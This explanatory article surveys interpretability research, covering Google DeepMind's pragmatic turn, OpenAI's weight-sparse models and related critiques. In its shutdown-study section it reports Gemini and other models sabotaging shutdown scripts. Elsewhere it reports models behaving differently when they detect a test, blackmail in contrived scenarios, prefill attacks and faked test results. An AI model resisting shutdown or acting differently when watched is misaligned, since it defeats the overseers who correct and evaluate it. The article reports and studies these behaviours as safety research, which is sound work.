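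These better test cases would make task-driven research attractive even if circuits had worked out well. The team says its strongest argument is now that the new approach seems to have more impact, which can be true even if reverse-engineering isn't hopeless. It "can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work" with time and investment, and says "we're not claiming that ambitious reverse-engineering is useless or should stop". It wants reverse-engineering to be one bet among several, and OpenAI's researchers are still pursuing it.

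The team does want people to judge ambitious work as they would any other work, by its results on tasks rather than by its reconstruction error. It expects this condition to be controversial. The condition could disadvantage ambitious projects, because half of a complete explanation may not be useful for any task.

### From a distant goal to a two-week check

Nobody can test directly whether a piece of research makes AGI safer, because AGI doesn't exist yet. The team therefore starts with a way its research could help and narrows this to a goal that would be a real step forward, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards the goal. For the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the goal was to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task was to suppress this behaviour in a current model.

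A proxy task is only good if success at it would convince researchers that they were closer to their goal. Such tasks can be hard to find. For example, researchers who want to detect deception in future systems might try to detect when current models lie, perhaps about having faked software test results. But they would first have to establish that the models were really being deceptive. The team thinks it would be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until researchers have better examples of deception.

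Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), probing and steering. Another simple method is the prefill attack, in which researchers begin the model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. They should use more complicated methods only when simple ones have failed. What counts as simple depends on what a researcher already has, so a group with trained cross-layer transcoders should treat attribution graphs as a standard tool.

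Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this procedure in a project the team supervised. They studied training data in which every example contains the same misleading cue, so filtering can't help. Their task was to stop a model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they tried removing the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning. Among other things, this could prevent emergent misalignment.

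Other projects start from curiosity, and the team sets a time limit for these. Researchers choose a setting that resembles future systems in some important way and explore it freely, usually for two weeks. Then they have to find an objective test of what they think they learned. If they can't, they should move on or extend the time, at most once. The team doesn't normally count GPT-2 small as a suitable setting, which would exclude the original study of the Mary and John circuit.

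The test also has to be meaningful outside interpretability. The team considers an SAE feature with a causal effect and a label about being tested to be weak evidence. It would be more convinced if steering with a vector built from test-related prompts made the model blackmail more often.

In another project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin explored what training for reasoning adds to a model. They ran the original model over text written by the reasoning model and measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token. The big differences occurred mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. When the researchers supplied the "Wait" themselves, the original model was fairly good at continuing from there.

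This suggested that the original model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test the idea, Venhoff and Arcuschin had the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should backtrack, which they triggered with a steering vector. This combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They had not planned this test in advance, which the team accepts as long as a test exists by the end.

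### Why Gemini resisted shutdown

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study, is the Google DeepMind team's favourite example of simple methods. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, which might be a sign of a drive to survive. The team looked for the cause of this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command called next_task to get each one, and submit all its answers at the end. The third time it ran the command, a message warned that running it again would shut the machine down. If the model complied, it would lose the chance to submit its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command again immediately. Looking around first or trying to submit early therefore counted as a failure, even though neither is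 sabotage.

Without advance warning, Gemini complied with the shutdown 7% of the time. When its instructions included a warning that a shutdown message might appear and an order to comply, it did so 84% of the time. In the remaining runs, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the script's permission to run.

The researchers then read Gemini's chain of thought. In every failure to comply, the reasoning included the need to complete the maths task or at least save progress. It also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, in 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one. The team inferred that Gemini had two conflicting instructions and could not tell which took precedence, so they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown did.

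| Version of the test | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Told to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, shutdown after the task is done | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

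The team did not examine the model's activations. Methods that use internals would have taken a lot of resources on a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the team stopped once simpler methods had worked. Chains of thought can mislead, but the prompt experiments don't rely on them being accurate. If Gemini had a strong drive to survive, it should have resisted when told that it would be wiped and replaced, or when asked to shut down after finishing its work. It did not resist in either case.

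The comparison is slightly confounded because the clarified prompt also told Gemini to keep running next_task. Gemini had sometimes stopped issuing commands altogether because it misinterpreted this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been misunderstandings about how to comply rather than conflicts over priorities.

Readers of the study disagreed about how reassuring it is. One argued that the danger comes from having a goal, not from an innate wish to live, since a model can't finish almost any task once it is shut down. On this view, Gemini followed exactly the reasoning that worries safety researchers, and the new prompt merely outweighed it. One of the study's researchers replied that a model that resists because of the task in its prompt differs from one that has learned in training to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The researcher considers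 the problem quite solvable if a sentence in the prompt can reliably override the resistance.

Another reader didn't think the warning was ambiguous, arguing that if you were taking a quiz and had been told to let anyone who asked take your pen, you wouldn't hide it. A researcher answered that Gemini seemed to treat the situation more like an escape room, where an announcement that the game will end early might be part of the game. That fits the chains of thought, but it also means the experiment can't show what Gemini would do if it believed the threat was real. Google DeepMind makes a similar point and concludes only that this environment provides little evidence of self-preservation, not that self-preservation is absent.

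The explanation may not extend to other models or prompts. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time even when the prompt explicitly told them not to. The prompt's wording matters a lot. Google DeepMind had tried an earlier set of Palisade's clarified prompts in its environment and found them less effective than its own prompts. But Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording. Nanda's team guesses that models specialised for coding treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve, but it can't investigate this because the models are closed.

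### Exploring first and testing later

Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic does similar work with less structure. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes the approach with Lindsey's help, the team picks an interesting question and tries whatever comes to mind, including features, probes, steering and prefills, until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that, and is wary of focusing too much on them.

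The Sonnet 4.5 work began when the team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more. Making the blackmail rate the target from the start would have been a mistake, because researchers would then have picked whichever vectors caused the most misbehaviour, whether or not they worked by suppressing the model's awareness of the test.

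Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers then noticed that the main axis of variation in their data seemed to represent the assistant character. This gave them their first testable questions, such as whether holding the model at the assistant end of the axis would make it more resistant to jailbreaks.

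Nanda's team admires this work and gives two reasons why it succeeds without a time limit. Lindsey's team is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model, so it is likely to find something interesting wherever it looks, and it has unusually good judgement about what to pursue. Nanda's team doesn't expect most readers to have these advantages.

That is plausible, but Google DeepMind's researchers have the first of these advantages too, and they still found that a goal helped. When they looked through transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, they found some awareness of being tested and signs of frustration, such as the remark "My trust in reality is fading". They say the work was much less productive before they had a goal, even a tentative one. The two teams may work best in different ways.

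### What the programme had produced by July 2026

In their July 2026 review, Shah and Farquhar use the term "model forensics" for investigations into whether suspicious behaviour came from bad intent, such as the shutdown study. The team has since supervised outside researchers to help establish this as a field. Gram, an automated auditing system from Google DeepMind's wider safety group, now includes a forensic step intended to isolate the root cause of any misbehaviour it finds. Sonnet 4.5 behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, but the wider group found that Gemini sometimes behaves worse, because it treats the test as one of strategic ability.

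Forensics requires less evidence than showing that a model is safe, which was the original hope. Google DeepMind concedes in its companion piece that interpretability is "weak at being complete or precise". To decide whether a model was scheming or confused on one occasion, investigators need enough evidence about that occasion but don't have to rule out bad intent everywhere else.

The team also investigated where Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from. After pretraining a model on a large body of text, developers train it on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and then reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning). *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the researchers, who warn that it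 may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that deleting the training examples that display a bad habit is often a surprisingly poor way to remove a habit caused by SFT. The paper considers seven possible explanations and examines three traits in a version of Gemini whose only post-training was SFT: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. The finding is a useful warning for developers, because a model can still learn the habit from a data set that looks clean.

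The programme also produced probes that catch misuse of Gemini, agents that compare two models, and the Gemma Scope 2 tools. Only some of the programme's work uses model internals. The probes read activations, and the Gemma Scope 2 tools decompose them. The shutdown study and the comparison agents rely entirely on what models write, and the SFT studies compare how differently trained versions of Gemini behave. Shah and Farquhar list the SFT studies under alignment instead of interpretability, although the interpretability team published them in its own series of updates.

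Internals may become more important again, because the team expects developers to move towards models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave no chain of thought to read. Shah and Farquhar call preparing for such models a key goal of the interpretability work, and point to a study of DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, that assesses how transparent such architectures are. But according to the earlier companion piece, nobody knows which of today's experimental models resemble the ones to come, so good proxy tasks are scarce for this work, which may be where the team needs them most.

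Shah and Farquhar believe that the team's change of direction significantly influenced interpretability research elsewhere, though this influence is hard to measure. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full time on pragmatic interpretability across all organisations.

### Discoveries nobody could have planned

Within days of the team's announcement, the interpretability researcher David Bau responded to it in a talk at a NeurIPS workshop. In the written version, *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600. The glassmakers had turned a decorative art into a practical one by grinding lenses for spectacles, which Bau calls one of the most important inventions in history. Galileo then used Venetian glass to build a telescope. He showed the senate distant ships, then pointed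 the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve. Bau wants interpretability researchers to likewise pursue questions that don't solve a practical problem, such as what it means to think or believe.

A reader named Davi objected that Galileo hadn't been idly curious, because he had thought for years about the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and added context to the essay. The amended story is easier to reconcile with the team's advice to explore settings where important discoveries are likely. It still doesn't fit a rule that would have required Galileo to name a practical use within two weeks, although the team would accept a correct prediction about Jupiter's moons as a test.

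A commenter on the team's post, whom others address as Richard, made a stronger version of the argument. Richard argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that asking researchers to justify projects by their impact within ten years steers them away from important scientific work. Another commenter, Rohin, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work.

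The team had anticipated this objection and answered that it "might be true". Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they agree that some people should do it. They argue that there is already too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most, and that the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose a pragmatic one. The dispute is therefore partly about how many researchers work on each approach, and the team says it is hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering in particular.

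### Getting better at the wrong task

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's approach, identifies a risk throughout it from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people try to maximise it. The more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is that better results on the task will stop reflecting progress towards the goal it represents.

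The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways in which success on the task might not mean progress toward the goal, to test on different data, and to replace the task when it no longer tracks the goal. The name "proxy task" is meant to remind researchers that the task only stands in for the goal.

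This helps when someone can see the divergence, but the goals concern future models that nobody can examine yet. One commenter said that prefill attacks may work today only because current models don't check for them. If so, a team that ranked methods by their success on current models would choose one that later stops working. The commenter suggested training a model to know about such attacks and comparing the methods again. A team member supported building models to test a specific prediction like this, but doubted that people would learn much from exploring artificial models more freely. Such tests can reveal only the failures that researchers have thought of, so they partly answer the objection.

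### Scores and understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay also posted on the blog of a writer called Yogesh, objects to judging research both by whether it reveals something real about the model and by whether it improves a number. Methods that use a model's internals take more resources than prompting. The essay argues that if these methods must outperform prompting to be kept, the field will keep whatever improves the number, including methods that explain nothing, and drop work that produces understanding but no immediate gain. It advises researchers to commit to one standard or the other.

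The team argues that a task can itself test understanding. In the auditing game, researchers had to find a model's hidden objective. The task can also be to make a successful prediction. In the shutdown study, researchers correctly predicted that a particular change to the prompt would end the model's resistance to being shut down. The team requires comparisons with simpler methods mainly when a project's contribution is a new method. When the contribution is an insight into a model, the team asks for a prediction that would have been unlikely to come true if the insight were wrong.

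This answers the essay in principle, as long as researchers keep the two kinds of project separate. The essay's main example, natural language autoencoders, is also weaker than it suggests, because the autoencoders proved useful in the auditing game. The essay says they fail by both standards, and it is right that nobody can trace a description back to part of an activation and that the descriptions may be false.

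The shutdown study, though, is an example of the pressure the essay describes. The team answered its question by reading and rewriting text, so it had no reason to find out how Gemini weighs two instructions against each other. Nobody knows whether the same process operates in the Codex models that kept resisting. Knowing the mechanism might have helped to answer that, but researchers who follow the rule to stop when the simplest method works will seldom look for it.

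### Whether the quest was a mistake from the start

Some critics think the team was years late in accepting their view. One commenter, who had deliberately left interpretability out of the 2021 paper *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, thanked Nanda for changing course in public and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah for keeping the approach dominant for so long. Many readers disagreed, and the replies were mostly about the role of great individuals in history.

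*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a page on Stanford's website, describes a more general form of this scepticism, which holds that as a system becomes more complex, a faithful explanation of it must too, until the explanation is no use to anyone. The long tail of heuristics that Nanda's team describes is what such sceptics would expect. But the team's successes came from explanations that leave out most of the model, so the argument counts much more against complete explanations than against useful partial ones.

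Nanda defends the ambitious goal as worth attempting despite a good chance of failure, because success would have mattered so much. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda also said that using a model's internals to understand it has "gone pretty great", even though full understanding hasn't. Nanda was harsher in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, saying that ambitious reverse-engineering was basically useless for the Sonnet 4.5 work.

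The disappointing results don't prove that the critics were right in 2021, because a reasonable gamble can still fail. Their complaint that too much of the field's effort went into one approach is harder to dismiss, since the team itself had come to suspect that the field over-invested in SAEs.

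## OpenAI's sparse models and the case for full understanding

Eighteen days before Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped pursuing near-complete reverse-engineering, OpenAI published research that pursued this goal by changing the networks themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which most of the weights, the learned numbers that connect one part of a network to another, are zero. Each neuron in an ordinary or "dense" network connects to thousands of others, so a neuron with a few dozen connections should be much easier to trace.

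In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI calls trying to fully understand a model "a very ambitious bet". It accepts that reading a model's chain of thought is more useful today, but thinks that method may stop working over time.

### Training with most weights at zero

The models resemble GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 numbers in the residual stream. OpenAI trained them on Python code it had generated with versions of GPT-4. After every training step, the researchers kept the weights largest in magnitude in each table and set the rest to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 2.0, −0.1, 0.3 and −1.5 gives 2.0, 0, 0 and −1.5. Training started with a dense network, and the number of weights kept fell steadily over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

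This should reduce superposition because spreading a concept over many neurons takes more connections than keeping it in one place, and the model has a fixed number of connections. The researchers also zero three quarters of the activations at most points in the network. They add one dense table that predicts the next token from the current token alone, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

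### Finding a circuit and testing it

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to follow a variable with ".add" if it was defined earlier as a set and "+=" if it was defined as a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it.

OpenAI's researchers describe a circuit in very fine detail. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The parts of the Mary and John circuit, by contrast, were whole attention heads.

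To find the circuit, the researchers give every node a switch m_i, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes:

x_i′ = m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) x̄_i

Here x_i is the node's activation and x̄_i is its average over the training data. Switching a node off therefore freezes it at its average, which is called mean ablation. The search then minimises

L = task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k controls how strongly the search favours small circuits. The researchers compare circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

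A circuit found this way is sufficient for the task, since the network can still do the task with everything else frozen. To test whether the circuit is also necessary, the researchers freeze it and leave the rest of the network running, and performance collapses. This second test matters because of self-repair. A network with a backup for the circuit could pass the sufficiency test and still do the task almost as well without it.

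The choice of average also matters. Wang and colleagues held unused heads at their average over sentences like the one about Mary and John. That average still contains what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, so the frozen heads can still supply it. An average over all the training data contains very little about any one task.

Activation patching between paired prompts can miss part of a circuit in a similar way. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching activations from one into the other doesn't reveal the part that copies the name. Gao and colleagues found that patching gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

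### How the model closes a string

Python allows either single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit that matches them has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow from input to output.

1. The model reads the opening quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
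2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last token is roughly constant, so the head attends to whichever earlier token has a large key, which is the opening quote.
3. The head copies the quote type from there to the last token. A positive value raises the logit of the closing double quote, and a negative one raises the logit of the closing single quote.

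Suppose, with invented numbers, that the query is 1, and the key is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening quote then receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) of the attention, or about 94%. If the quote type is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 at the other tokens, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94.

This is an algorithm that a person could have written. Working it out took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing leftover nodes by hand and checking the descriptions with patching experiments. But the explanation covers only the task. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network, and only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data. Treating the query as constant is also an approximation. Across the training data, it hurt the model's performance about 18% as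 much as removing the output that the query helps to produce.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

Anyone who knows that the model averages open brackets over the tokens can predict how it will fail. If the threshold is 0.15, one open bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and the model correctly treats the list as flat. Two in ten give 0.2, and it correctly treats the list as nested. But two in forty give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The model does make this mistake, and the researchers also caused the opposite one by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

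These predictions are the best evidence in the paper, because they held in the whole model and not only in the pruned circuit. Making the list longer also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests they may use a similar method. The explanation is still less complete than the one for quotation marks. The six channels it covers have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 edges. They only partly explained the circuit that tracks a variable's type.

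### Smaller circuits at a high price

When Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with the same loss on ordinary code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. More training data improves the model's predictions but generally makes its circuits bigger.

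The main obstacle is computing power. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of similar ability, to train and to run. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, but a sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Better software would help, but the researchers believe models of this kind can never match dense ones in efficiency, and they don't expect to build a frontier model this way.

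They hope instead for a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3. Researchers could study the circuits in these models to learn what to look for in larger ones. That goal was still distant in November 2026, when Barez and colleagues reported that it remained difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a harder problem in a comment on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the forum post that announced the paper. The circuitry for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues agree that the circuits for complex behaviour would be enormous at this level of detail, and they accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

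### Bridges to an ordinary model

People use dense models, so an explanation of a sparse one is worth much more if it carries over. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f_i, which converts the dense model's activation h_i(dense) into the sparse model's, and a decoder g_i, which converts it back. One part of the training minimises the conversion error:

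L = Σ_i [NMSE(f_i(h_i(dense)), h_i(sparse)) + NMSE(g_i(h_i(sparse)), h_i(dense))]

NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target. A small conversion error could still ruin the later layers, so the researchers also run hybrids, in which one model runs the early layers and the other runs the rest. They train the sparse model so that the hybrid's predictions match the dense model's. With L layers there are 2^L ways to mix the two models, so they use only mixtures that switch models once.

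The researchers tested the bridges by editing one node. In a sparse model, they changed the channel for quote type from "double" to "single", sent the change across the bridge, and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

The result shows that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that controls the quote type, which a steering vector can also do. It doesn't show that the dense model detects and copies quotation marks by the same steps as the sparse model, and the researchers call the work preliminary. One proposal is to train a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusal, which would need much less computing power than explaining everything.

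### Doubts about the pruned circuits

Pruning can also find a circuit that the model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, by a researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked sensible. To test whether pruning could mislead, the researcher then changed the task's correct answers. Originally, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or with "she" if the name was a woman's. In the altered task, the correct answers were "is" for men and "when" for women.

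Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this task correctly more than 95% of the time, although no model trained on stories should have a mechanism for it. The real task needed about 10 nodes. A commenter who works on a related method suggested how deleting parts of a model can create an ability. Suppose one node adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, so they cancel out. If pruning deletes only the second node, the remaining circuit raises the logit by 2, which the full model never did.

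The researcher found other mismatches. In one case, an attention head that focused on the name in the full model attended equally to every token in the pruned one. In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two names in the pruning data always had different genders, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first name, but pruning often found a circuit that used only the second.

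This criticism doesn't directly refute OpenAI's circuits. The researcher froze unused nodes at zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, and later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the simple pronoun task took about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit also predicted new mistakes in the full model, which a spurious circuit probably wouldn't do. The 16-fold difference in size is more vulnerable to the criticism, because it is an average over 20 tasks and the team examined only three circuits by hand.

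Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation isn't a perfect test. They would prefer causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap activations that supposedly mean the same thing and give supposedly irrelevant nodes any value they take in ordinary text. If the explanation of the circuit is right, the model should perform as well as before, but the sparse circuits generally don't pass this test.

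### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can study what a single weight does across all text, without pruning the model for a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted one weight at a time and had a language model describe where the sparse model's predictions changed. Each description was a short program that predicts whether the weight matters at any given token.

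To score a description, the researchers restored the deleted weight only where the program predicted it mattered and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. They then restored it everywhere else instead, which should reverse very little. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it in the predicted places leaves a rise of 0.002, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it elsewhere leaves a rise of 0.009, the other places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80, above the pass mark of 0.75. A description also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, so one that covered every token couldn't pass.

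| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model for Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse model for simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model for simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison supports OpenAI's idea without relying on its pruning method. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

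### Leo Gao's case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, the sparse-model paper's first author, has argued that other researchers are giving up on full understanding too early. Gao presents this as a personal view, not OpenAI's.

The argument for full understanding begins with questions that a model's behaviour can't settle, such as whether it is scheming. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program with print statements. Each one reveals a little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly, and often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were false.

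Gao also expects the first AGI to differ a lot from today's models. A safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time. If researchers know why a method works, they have a better chance of predicting whether it will carry over to AGI, or at least of noticing that it is about to fail.

Google DeepMind's team had worried that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Gao thinks it has plenty, even without an exact definition of full understanding. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with those predicted by its written explanation, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures, which leaves a lot of room to measure progress. Gao thinks the problem is incentives, because a more rigorous result often looks no more impressive than an older,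 looser one.

As evidence of progress, Gao notes that the Mary and John circuit contained over two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each and left out the MLPs, while sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer work, as Gao partly concedes, because Wang and colleagues explained an existing model, while OpenAI trained new ones to be easy to explain. Gao sees Anthropic's circuit tracing as part of the same ambition, but less rigorous and more scalable.

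One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible if it means that a person can answer any question about a model, because models absorb much of the detail of the world and nobody can hold all of it in their head. Gao's side could settle for answering one question at a time, given long enough. But to be certain of an answer, researchers would still have to account for all that detail to show that no hidden structure in the model overturns the answer. If they settle for good but uncertain arguments, the commenter saw no reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. Self-repair had also made the commenter less hopeful about how good those arguments could be.

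The objection is strong against promising full understanding, and the zero scores on strict tests are consistent with it. It is weaker against the research itself, most of which the commenter wanted to continue. The two camps also still differ in practice. Gao would count a more faithful circuit for closing brackets as progress even if it helped with nothing else, whereas *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls for a result on a task.

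In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding how models work, a goal it had shared with Gao. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write reveals less. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now.

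### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Researchers can also pursue full understanding through parameter decomposition, which doesn't require retraining the model. It splits the network's own weights into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. SAEs and transcoders instead split up activations and approximate the network with something of a different form.

The earliest version was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings to be practical, according to Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, which introduced a cheaper one. In April 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a third version to a complete language model. Its four core contributors work at Goodfire. The team writes each table of weights as

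W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V_c, from the incoming activation and writes one direction, U_c. If the activation x has nothing in the direction V_c, then V_c · x = 0 and the subcomponent does nothing on that input. Δ is whatever the subcomponents do not capture, and training keeps it small.

A separate network estimates how important each piece is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down, so that the model's behaviour depends on as few pieces as possible. To check the estimates, the researchers multiply each piece by a number between g and 1 and compare the resulting predictions with the original model's. A piece with g = 1 is therefore left unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled down by any amount or removed entirely.

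This version differs in that an adversary chooses m, searching for the values that do the most damage. This directly addresses the kind of cancellation that can cause errors in pruning. In the earlier example, two pieces add 2 and −2 to a logit. Deleting both changes nothing, so both could appear unimportant in an ordinary test. The adversary deletes only one of them, which changes the prediction, so training has to mark both as important.

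The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the tables for tokens. It appears to be the largest that anyone has decomposed this way. The method had room for 38,912 pieces, used about 10,000, and needed an average of 205 at each token. The researchers measured quality by asking how far through its training the original model had been when it was equally good at prediction:

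| What remained | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

The compute column is more informative than the loss because, as Greenblatt argued in 2023, a small gap in loss can represent most of what training added. The pieces that the method identifies as important perform like a model trained with 12% of the compute. That is still decent for the field, since an SAE with 16 million features scored 10% when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, though comparing such different models is risky.

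The decomposition also holds up only against a weak adversary. Its divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should survive every attack, because a strong enough adversary can exploit noise, but nobody knows how strong an attack it should survive.

The method does better on attention, which transcoders had left unexplained. It found pieces that span several heads and work together, including a pair that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The method gave better predictions than transcoders with the same number of active parts when each used its usual training objective. That advantage disappeared when both used the same objective, although the transcoders overfitted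 to theirs and the decomposition did not.

In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. A commenter doubted that its central assumption would hold for those models. The method looks for pieces that matter on few tokens, but the circuits that matter most for safety may be useful on many. If a model were deceiving people throughout its work, the circuit responsible might be active most of the time.

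### Having AI agents do the work

At a day per circuit, people can't explain a large model by hand, but AI agents might be able to. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program, so the correct explanation was known. The agent received the circuit and had to say what each part did. It observed the part, proposed a hypothesis, wrote code to test it by intervening, and tried again if the test failed.

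| Model running the agent | Right type of role | Quality of description | Right overall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |

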